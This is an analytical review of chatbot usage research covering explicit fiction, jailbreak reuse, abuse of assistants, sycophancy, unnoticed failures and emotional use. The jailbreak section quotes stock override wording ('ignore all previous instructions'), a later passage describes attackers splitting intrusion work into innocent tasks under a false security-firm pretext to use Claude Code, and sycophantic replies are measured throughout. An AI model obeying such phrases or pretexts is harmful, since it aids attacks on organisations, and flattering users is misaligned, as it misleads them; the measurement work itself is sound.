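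Of the conversations, 34% were classed as fiction, 10% were classed as explicit, and 17% were flagged as toxic. Fiction accounts for 71% of the flagged conversations and 90% of the explicit ones. The classifiers flagged 35% of the fiction but only about 7% of everything else.

The explicit count is probably too low. On 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, o4-mini found 69% of the explicit ones, and 84% of those it marked as explicit were. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%, though this figure is rough because the sample would have contained only a few dozen explicit conversations.

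About 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The most prolific user started thousands of conversations over several months with nearly the same scene, in which a video-game character goes into labour at school. When Gupta and colleagues kept just one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. They did not repeat the calculation for toxicity, but the toxic share would presumably also fall a lot, since most of the flagged conversations are fiction.

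The "sexual" label covers material of very different seriousness. Erotica about adults may break a company's rules, but it usually has no victim. Sexual material about children is far more serious, and it also appears in the logs. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, sorted unsafe prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier that has a separate category for child sexual exploitation. The unsafe prompts were heavily concentrated in that category, along with hate and other sexual content. The number of prompts taken from each category was capped, so the sample can't show how common such requests are. But their presence is a reason not to dismiss the 33,968 sexual conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as harmless fantasy.

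Explicit use may be rarer on mainstream services. Hicke and Tomlinson classed only 0.6% of conversations by Bing Copilot's light users as pornographic, and 0.2% of those by its heavy users. But they gave each conversation a single subject, so some erotic stories may have been counted as creative writing. People may also have avoided asking Copilot for erotica because they expected it to refuse. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content.

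### Copied jailbreaks

Most users don't invent their own jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt that 211 WildChat users sent 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. Those users accounted for roughly one in a thousand of the IP addresses in the dataset.

Users also reused jailbreak prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zeng and colleagues searched its English conversations for typical jailbreak wording, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. They found it in 6,403 user turns, only 2,199 of which were distinct. One well-known template appeared 191 times.

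An LLM judge confirmed about 82% of a sample of these matches as real jailbreak attempts, so about 0.35% of user turns are real attempts. This measures how often people try. A developer deciding how many kinds of attack to defend against would want the number of different texts, and someone estimating how many people misuse chatbots would want the number of users. With this much copying, the three measures could lead to different conclusions. A new template that spreads on a forum might double the number of attempts in a month while adding only one new text.

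The timing also suggests that people arrive with a prepared prompt. Zeng and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with aggressive demands and false claims of authority, a category that appeared in 1.14% of opening messages but 0.53% of second messages.

### Abuse aimed at the chatbot

Classifiers also fail to distinguish a user who insults the chatbot from one who asks it to write an insult. Zeng and colleagues studied this with two detectors: the Moderation API's harassment and hate flags, and a list of phrases for insults, threats, jailbreak wording and other hostile or coercive language directed at the assistant.

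Only 7% of the user turns flagged by either detector were flagged by both. The phrase list missed most requests for toxic content, while the API missed most jailbreaks, because a user can tell a model to ignore its rules without using offensive language. An LLM judge then checked 223 turns that only the API had flagged for harassment or hate, and judged that only 8% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked the model for toxic material, such as racist jokes.

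Together the two detectors flagged 3.0% of user turns. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.90% of user turns contained mistreatment of the assistant, with an uncertainty range of 0.82% to 0.99%. Their definition of mistreatment is broad, and about half of the confirmed matches from the phrase list were coercion or sexual pressure rather than insults or threats.

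The narrow margin around the 0.90% estimate is misleading because it accounts for false alarms but not missed cases. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found four that should have been flagged. If those 29 were at all typical, missed cases would far outnumber the ones in the estimate. Twenty-nine turns are too few to produce a new estimate, but they show that 0.90% could be much too low.

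Insults and other openly hostile messages became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations with at least twelve user turns. This looks like growing frustration. Jailbreaks peaked early, which suggests they were planned.

Users were also more hostile after the model apologised. The phrase list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology, compared with 1.66% of messages that followed other replies. The difference shrank but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for refusals, the length of the conversation and whether the user had already been hostile. More than half of the real apologies in their sample offered no fix. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models may learn to apologise to placate people, which then annoys them further. That is plausible, but models also apologise when they have failed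 at something, and the failure alone might explain the anger. An experiment that changed only the apology could distinguish between these explanations.

### Requests that could enable serious harm

None of the Moderation API's categories in these studies covers biological weapons, hacking or fraud. A calm request for help growing a dangerous pathogen or adapting malware may get no flag, while a teenager's gory vampire story gets several. The toxicity rate could therefore fall while dangerous requests rise.

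Llama Guard 3 is a broader classifier, with 14 categories that include weapons capable of mass harm, non-violent crime and misuse of code tools. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* uses 200 prompts, including 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and none of those 68 concern such weapons. This is weak evidence that requests about them are rare, because the paper filled each category with prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and used the chat log only where the benchmark had too few. It took another 60 prompts from the log to reflect what real users ask. Even if those 60 had been a random sample of the log's unsafe prompts, finding no weapons requests among them would still allow for a true share of up to about 5%.

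A larger sample would narrow that range, but requests that are dangerous only in some contexts would still be hard for a classifier to identify. A question about how a computer network checks passwords might come from a student, an administrator or an attacker. Public logs rarely contain enough from each user to tell them apart.

Companies can examine an account's whole history, and their misuse reports describe cases that readers of a public log would probably miss. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it reported that attackers, whom it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used the same tool to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent,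 and told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. A toxicity classifier would probably not have flagged those messages.

These reports are poor evidence of how common such misuse is. They cover only cases that a company detected and chose to publish, with no estimate of how many similar accounts it missed. Anthropic's estimate for election-related violations is closer to a real rate, but it covers only one narrow kind of misuse. Even an accurate rate would be a bad measure of the damage, since a tiny number of users ran the campaign against thirty organisations, while LMSYS-Chat-1M's 33,968 sexual conversations may have harmed very few people.

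## Sycophancy-inviting requests and failures users do not notice

Sycophancy is harder to count than insults or sex scenes. A moderation classifier can usually recognise those from the words alone, but the same reply can be flattery in one conversation and honest advice in another. For example, a user might ask whether it was fair to ban her sister's dog from her wedding, and the chatbot might answer that it was perfectly fair. To call that reply sycophantic, a researcher would need to know whether the ban was fair and what the user hoped to hear, but the log contains only her side of the quarrel.

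Researchers therefore need to count sycophancy-inviting requests separately from sycophantic replies. A request invites sycophancy if it makes a flattering or agreeing answer tempting, as the wedding question does. The model is sycophantic only if it then flatters or agrees without good reason. It can answer an inviting request honestly, and it can also flatter someone who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

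Researchers can collect the information missing from logs by running an experiment. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) records which way each participant leans on a decision, and calls a model sycophantic if it offers more considerations for that leaning than against it. The experiment covers 30 decisions, with an opening message for each side. If a model supports whichever side the message favors, the evidence alone can't explain its answers. Logs rarely contain the same question from people who lean opposite ways.

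Users can run a similar test themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who detected sycophancy in ChatGPT by pretending to be someone else, reframing a question or checking the answer in books. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), human raters asked to look for sycophancy gave much higher ratings to chatbots designed to be sycophantic than to those designed not to be. But the scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately, and an excited reply can still be accurate.

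The answer a user hoped to hear is the hardest thing to infer from a conversation. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), users explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Three leading models struggled to infer these thoughts from the conversations, because several motives could fit the same text.

### Requests for a judgement or a decision

It is easier to count requests. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked for people who treat a chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions. They divided such questions into four tasks. For each task, they distinguished an "oracle" request, which hands the judgement to the model, from one that leaves it with the user:

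| Task | Oracle request | Other request | Oracle share, WildChat | Oracle share, ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: asks for common reasons | over 90% | over 90% |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: asks whether a manager was unfair | Deliberator: asks what might make criticism fair | over 90% | over 90% |
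| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: asks for a plan for the evening | Strategist: asks for some options | 44% | 45% |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: asks for a whole message | Editor: asks for changes to a draft | 56% | 52% |

Requests in the Evaluator role come closest to inviting sycophancy. Someone who asks for a plan for the evening gives the model little to flatter, so the oracle count is much broader than a count of requests that invite sycophancy.

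The researchers started with 1.8 million English conversations from WildChat and used a language model to pick out messages that contained anything personal or subjective. This left 60,376 prompts, and an LLM judge placed 18% of them in one of the eight roles. The share was 38% for the 8,526 prompts in ThoughtTrace, which dates from 2026. These percentages include both kinds of request, so they are not rates of oracle use.

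The 18%, or 11,087 prompts, is also a share of only the messages that passed a filter. If the filter covered all 1.8 million conversations, those prompts came from at most about 0.6% of them. The true share could be higher, since nobody measured how many personal messages the filter missed.

The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with two human experts about as often as they agreed with each other. On 219 examples, its agreement with them was 0.65 and 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. So the main limit on accuracy is that many messages fit more than one role.

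### Is oracle use growing?

Cheng, Lam and colleagues report that oracle use increased between 2023 and 2026, but the evidence is uneven. In WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator roles grew as a share of the prompts that fitted any role (p = 0.04 for each), while the Strategist role shrank (p = 0.004). When the researchers measured the roles as shares of all filtered prompts, only the rise in Interpreter requests remained statistically significant. A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence here because, with eight roles tested, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would show a "significant" trend by luck.

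The period the data covers is also unclear. The paper describes its WildChat data as ending in May 2024, but its 3.2 million conversations match WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025. If the later conversations are in the analysis, the automated traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson found could have affected the trend. The paper mentions removing only one burst of more than 800 nearly identical queries.

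Better evidence comes from 52 people in the United States who ran their ChatGPT or Claude histories through a labelling tool and gave the researchers only the labels. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among messages that fitted a role, the oracle share rose steadily. Oracle messages also rose from 7.3% of all messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but this trend was not statistically significant. The 7.3% figure is also almost meaningless, because it represents about six of 82 messages, all from three people.

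The last two years, from September 2024 to August 2026, contain far more messages. Over that period, the odds that a message asked for a judgement of right and wrong rose by 49% a year in conversations about work and learning, and by 31% a year in those about relationships. Requests for a decision became more common in conversations about work but not in those about relationships. These figures are the study's best evidence that sycophancy-inviting requests are increasing, although with only 52 people, a few heavy users could account for the trend.

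The donors also weren't typical users. The researchers accepted only people who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. The study therefore can't show what share of all users ask for this kind of advice, which companies can better determine from their own records.

### People misjudge their own use

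Before donating their messages, participants ranked eight roles by how often they had used AI for each in the past six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, while random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Having the AI decide what they should do was the most common role in their messages, but as a group they ranked it fourth. Getting more information to make a judgement was the second least common, but they ranked it second.

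Wording may explain part of this gap. The judge counted a request to plan the evening as asking for a decision, while the person who sent it might have described it as getting help with next steps. The survey also covered six months of use, while some histories went back years. Even so, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate when they saw it, and 35 expressed surprise. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said their use was about right.

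Surveys are therefore a poor substitute for logs in measuring how much people rely on chatbots for judgement. People may be especially likely to remember the uses they are proud of.

### How replies affect later requests

How a chatbot replies can also change what people ask it next. Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Since the challenging chatbot had about the same effect as the sycophantic one, flattery cannot be the whole explanation. People may ask any chatbot for more verdicts if it gives them readily.

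In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision with a language model, but about half thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, and the others did so in 11.1%. The two groups' first messages did not differ significantly, so most of the difference appeared after the model began replying. The model that posed as a person may have replied in a way that drew fewer such requests.

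To see whether this behaviour was limited to older models, the researchers had newer ones answer the WildChat and ThoughtTrace prompts. An LLM judge labelled a reply "oracular" if it supplied the interpretation, decision or text itself. GPT-5.5 gave oracular replies more often than any other model family they tested. But an oracular reply isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a reply that bluntly tells a user she was wrong is also oracular. The study therefore doesn't show how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

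### How ordinary requests differ from sycophancy tests

Researchers usually measure sycophancy with questions chosen to invite it. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these test questions with WildChat. One test set, AITA, contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and includes only those where the poster was in the wrong. Another contains open-ended requests for personal advice, and a third contains messages about conflicts with other people.

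The researchers gave six language models 500 prompts from each set and asked for three guesses about the user. They also had models score how much each user was seeking validation, from 0 to 1:

| Source of the prompts | Guesses containing the word "validation" | Average validation-seeking score |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2% | 0.21 |
| AITA | 25% | 0.73 |
| Personal advice | 26% | 0.62 |
| Conflicts with other people | 27% | 0.66 |

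By the word count, validation is more than ten times as common in the sycophancy tests as in WildChat, where the guesses mostly concern creative writing. The 2% figure counts a single word, and each prompt received three guesses, so it does not measure the share of users who want validation. The gap between the sets is more reliable than either figure because the same models labelled all the sets.

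A high rate of sycophancy on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Suppose that 2% of requests seek validation, and that a model flatters the user in 60% of those but only 5% of the rest. The model's rate would be 60% on a benchmark made up only of validation-seeking questions but about 6% in ordinary use, where four-fifths of the flattery would occur in requests unlike those on the benchmark.

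The tests are still useful for comparing models. A random sample of 500 WildChat prompts might contain only ten or so that seek validation, and the log would not show who was right. AITA posts come with a verdict from the forum's readers, so a researcher can tell when a model defends someone the readers thought was wrong. WildChat is also an extreme comparison because it contains so much fiction and programming. The gap would probably be smaller on a service where people ask for more personal advice.

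Models may overestimate how often people want reassurance. In one part of the study, participants read questions that indirectly sought validation, such as "Does my resume look okay? I'm embarrassed by it." They chose reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time when judging what the asker wanted in general, but 58% of the time when imagining that they were asking an AI. For AITA posts, the share fell from 68% to 54%. People seem to expect more objective answers from chatbots than from each other, though the participants were only imagining a conversation and actual users may have wanted something else.

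A model's estimate of what the user wants also appears to affect its reply. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked their estimate of whether a user wanted emotional support. Strengthening that signal made the replies more emotionally validating, and weakening it made them less so. This supports the idea that models flatter people partly because their estimates of what people want are wrong. Adjusting the signal worked much less well on factual errors, probably because a model that lacks the right answer can't correct the user. The models studied, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were fairly old, so newer models may produce different estimates.

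### Failures without a complaint

If a sycophantic reply pleases the user, nothing in the conversation will look wrong, and other mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unnoticed mistakes in 100,000 English conversations from the first WildChat release. It excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal and those that WildChat's metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, so the sample mostly shows ordinary use.

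The model labeled 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure. In 7,632 of these (12%), the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot. In 49,368 (79%), the user gave no sign of a problem. The other 5,557 (9%) had failures of both kinds. A company that relied on complaints to find failures would therefore miss most of them.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures without a visible reaction into eight types, and one conversation could have several:

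| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a complaint, but the goal is unmet |
| Silent mismatch | The model answers a different question, and nobody mentions it |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with confidence, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The model keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections |
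| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Partial recovery | Someone corrects a mistake, but the goal is only partly met |
| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet, and no other type fits |

Walkaways were the most common, followed by silent mismatches and confidence traps. All three appeared in more conversations than visible failures did. Mystery failures appeared in only ten conversations. Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing.

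None of the eight types is sycophancy. A reply that wrongly tells a user she was right might count as a confidence trap, but only if the judge recognised the error. Models also tagged users who were seeking validation, and the published agreement figures imply that two models applied this tag about 3% of the time on average. This is close to the previous study's 2% and also suggests that such requests are a small part of WildChat.

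### What the 79% measures

The 79% figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had almost no chance to react to a bad reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no visible reaction. If every failure in a one-message conversation counted as invisible, these figures imply that about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three-quarters, came from one-message conversations.

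Many of those users may have noticed the problem and gone elsewhere. Others may have got what they needed and left without saying so. The study's term "invisible" is accurate in that the log shows no reaction, but this doesn't mean that 79% of failures fooled the user. For people who kept talking, 50% is the better figure, and even they may have noticed mistakes they didn't mention.

The number of failures is also uncertain, because Potts and Sudhof mainly checked one language model against another. They read samples of conversations to develop the categories but did not compare the final labels with human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reportedly agreed 94% of the time on whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, but that figure is an average over four yes-or-no labels. The figures for each label imply that the models put about 12% of conversations in different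 categories.

Even this agreement is partly a result of the method. At the final stage, both models read the same short report instead of the conversations. The report listed tags, such as "factual error", that three models had given each conversation earlier. The two models then agreed closely on which conversations were confidence traps (kappa 0.92), but agreement on the factual-error tag itself was only 0.49. When the models worked directly from the conversations, their agreement on confidence traps fell to 0.51. If the report was wrong, both models would make the same mistake, so their high agreement does not show that the failures were real.

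To update the results, the researchers had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 single-message conversations. They report that the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The starting figure may be wrong, since the rate for single-message conversations works out to about 57% from the full sample's totals, but the improvement is large either way.

They also conclude that most failures are still invisible. This result was almost inevitable, because every conversation in the test ended after one reply, before the user could react. The test can show that newer models make fewer mistakes, but not whether users have become better or worse at noticing them. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own replies, which may have made its failure rate look lower.

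### Security and privacy questions

Researchers can check the answers to some questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.7 million distinct English prompts from WildChat for questions about digital security and privacy. Three language models voted on whether each prompt was relevant, and identified 14,727, or about 0.9%. Users asked whether a shopping app was safe, how to appeal against an account ban and how to keep a scammer busy with fake replies.

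The classifier's errors are hard to estimate from its test set. On 500 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand, it found 86% of the security and privacy questions, and 98% of the prompts it flagged were such questions. The researchers had used keywords to find likely examples, so these questions made up about 15% of the test set. The results imply one false alarm among the other 426 prompts. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 14,727 flagged prompts would be false alarms. The real number is probably lower, because prompts that contain security keywords are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

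Of 450 prompts read more closely, 50 from each of nine subjects, a third asked for general knowledge, 12% for help with defence and 7% for help with something harmful or offensive. These figures don't represent the whole log, because rare subjects contributed as many prompts as common ones.

Kim and colleagues chose 270 requests for advice and had five newer models answer each one ten times, instead of judging WildChat's old replies. Two models drafted a checklist of what a good answer should contain, two researchers reviewed it, and three models then scored the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 ("good") on 98% of the questions, compared with 94% for Gemini 3.1, 91% for Claude Opus 4.7, 77% for Qwen 3 and 47% for Llama 4. In one reply, Llama 4 mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

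These scores also depend on LLM judges, which showed a clear bias. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own replies the highest average score. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the judges were also the three best-performing models. The large gap between them and Llama 4 is more reliable than the small differences among the three.

High-scoring answers could still contradict each other. Kim and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether HTTPS, the secure form of a web connection, makes a site safe. It answered once that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption, and both answers scored 9 or more. Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers of the five models but the worst on average, so asking a chatbot the same question twice is not a reliable way to catch its mistakes.

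## Company counts of personal and emotional use

Public logs can't show how common personal conversations are on the major chatbots, because the people in them aren't typical users, but the companies can count across their whole service. The best-known count is in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who are OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. The paper classifies 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play. Company figures for similar-sounding uses now run as high as 15%, and most of the difference comes from how the companies count.

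### How OpenAI classified the messages

The researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The senders were logged-in adults on consumer plans. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but the percentages are shares of messages.

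Deming explains in his newsletter, forklightning, why the study labelled single messages rather than whole conversations. Some people keep one conversation going indefinitely and jump between subjects, so a single label for all of it would mean little. A message such as "make it shorter" can be just as hard to label on its own. As a compromise, GPT-5 labelled each message using the ten before it as context. It gave every message exactly one of 24 topics. It also labelled whether the message was related to work, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done, or was just expressing a thought or feeling. The researchers did not read any of the messages themselves.

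The team checked these labels by comparing the model's answers with human ones on messages from WildChat. Like checks of other LLM judges, this one is weakest for rare topics. If messages about relationships were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, a random sample of 200 messages would contain only about four of them.

The main result was that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages eightfold. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of people who had signed up at about the same time, so newcomers with different interests explain only a minority of it. ChatGPT's users may therefore have changed their habits more than Bing Copilot's did, although the same pattern could appear if people who wanted ChatGPT only for work stopped using it.

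Much of the non-work use in the study was not emotional. Practical guidance, the largest topic, made up 28.3% of messages, and more than a third of those were tutoring and teaching. Recipes, shopping and looking up facts made up much of the rest of non-work use.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release, described in *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026). The October 2026 version uses a million messages a month and keeps the same classifier instructions. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-work messages rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The 67.8% shouldn't be compared with the paper's 73% to conclude that personal use has recently fallen, because OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, and the new series starts lower than the old one.

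### What 1.9% of messages amounts to

People soon cited the 1.9% figure to argue that worries about emotional use were exaggerated. A *Harvard Business Review* article had named "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. Deming replied in forklightning that the article relied on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora, and that its claim was "not true at all in our data". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists the idea that AI is becoming our therapist and companion as a myth.

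Deming is right that forum posts are a bad way to rank uses, since people post about what they find remarkable. But even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a lot of messages. The total was 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, or about 18 billion a week (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The 1.9% on relationships and personal reflection comes to about 340 million messages a week, and the 0.4% on games and role-play comes to about 72 million.

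These figures are rough because the topic shares seem to be averages over the whole sampling period. In the study, for example, writing's share was 28.1% overall but had fallen to 24% by the end.

A share of messages also doesn't show how many people sent them. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 340 million messages is roughly one for every two users. If the senders averaged ten messages each, there were about 34 million of them, or 5% of users. If they averaged a hundred, there were 3.4 million.

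The one-topic rule probably also hides some personal messages. If a man asks ChatGPT to soften a letter to his estranged brother, OpenAI files the request under writing, as "personal writing or communication". If he asks how to sleep after a break-up, the message could go under health and self-care. But many messages about relationships don't involve distress. The 1.9% counts messages by subject, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on emotional reliance.

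### Emotional conversations with Claude

In a 2025 study of emotional use, Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective", meaning that people came for coaching, counselling, companionship, role-play or relationship advice. BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* reports that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

Anthropic first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, because in its pilot on WildChat, many conversations that seemed emotional were requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses. The filter also removed ordinary short stories but kept interactive role-play and help with a personal letter to a friend. The estranged brother's letter could therefore have counted as emotional use in Anthropic's study and as writing in OpenAI's.

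One conversation could receive several labels. In every category except sexual role-play, most conversations were also labeled as interpersonal advice. Adding up the categories would therefore count many conversations twice.

To see what its six categories missed, Anthropic asked Claude the broader question of whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those Claude judged significant, 86% also fell into at least one of the categories. The rest were often requests for medical information, interpretations of dreams or readings of poems, which the company had left out on purpose. This is good evidence that the categories cover most of what they should, but it isn't conclusive, because the same kind of model answered both questions and could have overlooked the same conversations twice.

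The study also reports that people tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of these conversations than at the start. Anthropic compared the first three user messages with the last three in conversations with at least six, and found few large shifts in either direction.

The method behind that result is fine for tracking tone, but it can't show that Claude improved anyone's wellbeing. The model was instructed to score only how feelings were expressed and to ignore the subject, and the instructions included "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. By this measure, someone whose chatbot has just confirmed a delusion could look better off at the end of the conversation.

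### Personal guidance and life advice

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted a broader category of use. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found that in 37,657 of these (5.9%), people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, such as whether to take a job. General questions on the same subjects didn't count.

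Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The new study counted different kinds of conversations from the previous year's, so the increase from 2.9% to 5.9% does not mean that emotional use doubled. For example, the new study added questions about credit card debt and dropped romantic role-play.

Anthropic also had a model judge how often Claude's guidance was sycophantic, for instance by agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People ask about relationships much more often than spirituality, so relationships accounted for more of the sycophantic conversations: about 1,100, or a third of the total, calculated from the published shares.

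Anthropic therefore focused on relationship advice when it trained its next models. In a test that resumed old conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company says it can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models.

The highest figure comes from an internal document that OpenAI didn't publish. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on 29 November 2026 that, according to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice. Nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. An employee gave the newspaper the document, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). In it, OpenAI's researchers also warned that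 the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions. Other outlets have repeated the figures, including Sky TG24 in *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), but these reports don't corroborate them because they rely on the same document.

### Why the figures differ

| What the company counted | Service and date | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and role-play | ChatGPT, May 2024 to July 2025 | Messages, one topic each | 0.4% |
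| Relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT, May 2024 to July 2025 | Messages, one topic each | 1.9% |
| Companionship and role-play | Claude, April 2025 | Conversations | under 0.5% |
| All "affective" use | Claude, April 2025 | Conversations, several labels allowed | 2.9% |
| Personal guidance | Claude, March and April 2026 | Conversations, filtered for unique users | 5.9% |
| Life advice | ChatGPT, reported November 2026 | Conversations | about 15% |

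Definitions explain a lot of this range. "Life advice" can cover money, careers and health, while "relationships and personal reflection" covers them only if the user talks about feelings. Even small changes in wording can have large effects. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations in the Rutgers panel of ChatGPT users, while health guidance works out at about 1.6% in Anthropic's 2026 study. The services and samples differ, but the two studies also measured different things. For example, a user who asks what a normal blood pressure is has asked about health but not for guidance.

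The figures still differ when the comparison is limited to relationships. "Nearly half" of 15% is about 7% of ChatGPT conversations. The published ChatGPT figure is 1.9% of messages, and relationship guidance is about 0.7% of Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample.

Counting messages instead of conversations could account for much of the gap between the two ChatGPT figures. Suppose that 7% of conversations involve a relationship problem, that all conversations have the same number of messages, and that only a quarter of the messages in those conversations are about the problem. Then about 1.8% of all messages would be about relationships, close to the published figure. For example, a woman might ask for a recipe, a train time and a birthday present for her mother, and then mention that she and her mother aren't speaking. But if people who discuss relationships talk about little else,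 and do so at length, counting messages would raise the share. OpenAI would have to publish both counts for the same conversations to settle this.

The results also depend on the product. Claude attracts more programmers than ChatGPT does, and their coding conversations make every personal category a smaller share of the total. Anthropic's filter for unique users may partly offset this by reducing the weight of people who start dozens of coding conversations. A companion service such as Replika would give very different results.

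The date probably matters least. In OpenAI's series, practical guidance rose only from 26.1% of messages in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Life advice could have grown within that category or under other labels, but nothing in the series suggests an eightfold increase.

The most useful figure depends on the harm in question. Bad advice can hurt someone who feels no attachment to the chatbot, so the broad counts of 5.9% and 15% are the relevant ones for that harm, although the 15% figure has not been officially published. For harms to people who treat a general-purpose chatbot as a companion, the figures below 0.5% are more relevant.

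### Weekly signs of crisis and reliance

In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI tried to identify users in trouble, which none of the counts above do. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

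OpenAI tried to count only attachment that harmed a user's relationships or wellbeing or interfered with their obligations. The figure should therefore exclude someone who only thanks the chatbot warmly every night.

The published rates also give a rough idea of how often these users showed signs of attachment. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. If 0.15% of users sent the 0.03% of messages that OpenAI flagged for attachment, they averaged about five flagged messages each. This estimate assumes that one flagged message was enough to flag a user. Five such messages could come from a person having one bad evening or from someone who has been withdrawing from family for months, and a single week's count isn't enough to tell which.

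The rates are so low that a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of unaffected users would produce the whole attachment figure. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably. The estimates could also miss many cases, because people can hide their distress or never mention the friends they have stopped seeing.

The rates also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Suicidal thoughts and psychosis are common enough that any service with 800 million users would include many people who have them, even if it did no harm. Whatever the cause, their presence is a strong reason to care how the model answers them. The rates are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced its main models.

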